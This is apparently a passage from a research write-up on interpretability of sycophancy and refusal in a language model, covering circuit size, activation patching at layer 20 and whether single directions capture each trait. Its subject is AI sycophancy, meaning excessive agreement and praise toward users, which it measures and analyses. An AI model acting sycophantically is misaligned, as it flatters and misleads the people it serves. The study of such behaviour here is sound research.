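Removing the smaller circuit eliminated sycophancy almost completely, but the circuit could hardly produce any by itself. The larger circuit recovered about 91% of the behaviour relative to the score of 22.84 under the opposite instruction, although its output faithfulness was below the usual threshold. There was no random circuit of equal size for comparison, so we don't know how much of this recovery comes from including nearly 100,000 edges.

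The sycophancy circuit may be large partly because the questions vary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that searching a mixture of two tasks can return a single faithful circuit that combines separate mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports almost no overlap between the circuits for two groups of sentence templates for the same task. If different questions lead to sycophancy through different mechanisms, averaging over all of them will produce a broad circuit even if each mechanism is narrow. Searching separately within groups of similar questions would test this.

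### How much sycophancy passes through the direction

The researchers also measured the coordinate's role without a circuit. For each question, they stored a sycophantic answer and a normal one. They measured the preference for the sycophantic answer as its average log-probability per token minus that of the normal answer. This preference was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the opposite instruction, a difference of 0.3968.

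They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its layer 20 state with values from the other run.

| Part of the state replaced | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
| Coordinate along the response direction | 29.73% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.51% |
| Complete state | 80.80% |

Replacing the coordinate lowers the preference only to about 0.13, so the model still favours the sycophantic answer. Replacing the complete state lowers it to about −0.07. Some of the difference remains even then, probably because the replacement covers only the response, and later layers can still attend to the sycophantic instruction in the prompt.

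Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that the percentages are not additive fractions. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole when the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. Here the effects of the two parts sum to 78.24%, close to the complete state's 80.80%. Replacing the coordinate first removes 29.73%, and replacing it last adds 32.29 percentage points, so it accounts for somewhat more than a third of the complete state's effect. That is a lot for one direction among thousands, but the rest of the state accounts for most of the effect.

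Replacing a single coordinate can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction that mixes two parts. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but normally hardly varies. Replacing the coordinate along this direction changes the output through the second part, so the direction appears to have a role that it doesn't have in ordinary runs. One can check for this by removing the part that doesn't affect the output and repeating the replacement with what is left. If the effect stays about the same, this illusion is unlikely. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report no such check.

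Sycophancy may involve more than one direction. The scoring instructions counted both excessive agreement and praise as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that these lie along nearly perpendicular directions in several models, and that steering one changed the other very little. A direction averaged over all sycophantic responses could mix the two and represent neither well.

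This explanation is less convincing if refusal has more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds distinct directions for them, although steering along any of these directions has similar effects. The harmful prompts in the Qwen study may mostly belong to related categories, which could make refusal look simpler than it is.

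The apparent difference between the traits also comes partly from the tests. The 94.2% for refusal comes from restoring a coordinate after an ablation based on removing that same coordinate, while the 29.73% for sycophancy comes from changing the instruction. Refusal has no matching experiment in which a harmless prompt replaces the harmful one, so we can't conclude that refusal passes through its direction three times as much as sycophancy does.

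### Other models and traits

All these results come from one model. The findings on transmission have the best support elsewhere, since Cheng and colleagues also found small circuits for refusal steering in three other models. There is less evidence that refusal has such a compact origin. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, needed 28–48% of the earlier attention and MLP blocks to reproduce most of the steering effect in four models, though shares of blocks are hard to compare with shares of edges.

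The method also requires a direction that affects behaviour, and some traits may not have one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models had no usable direction for giving in when a user pushes back. In such a model, a researcher would have no coordinate to reconstruct and would have to use several directions together or search directly from the input to the output.
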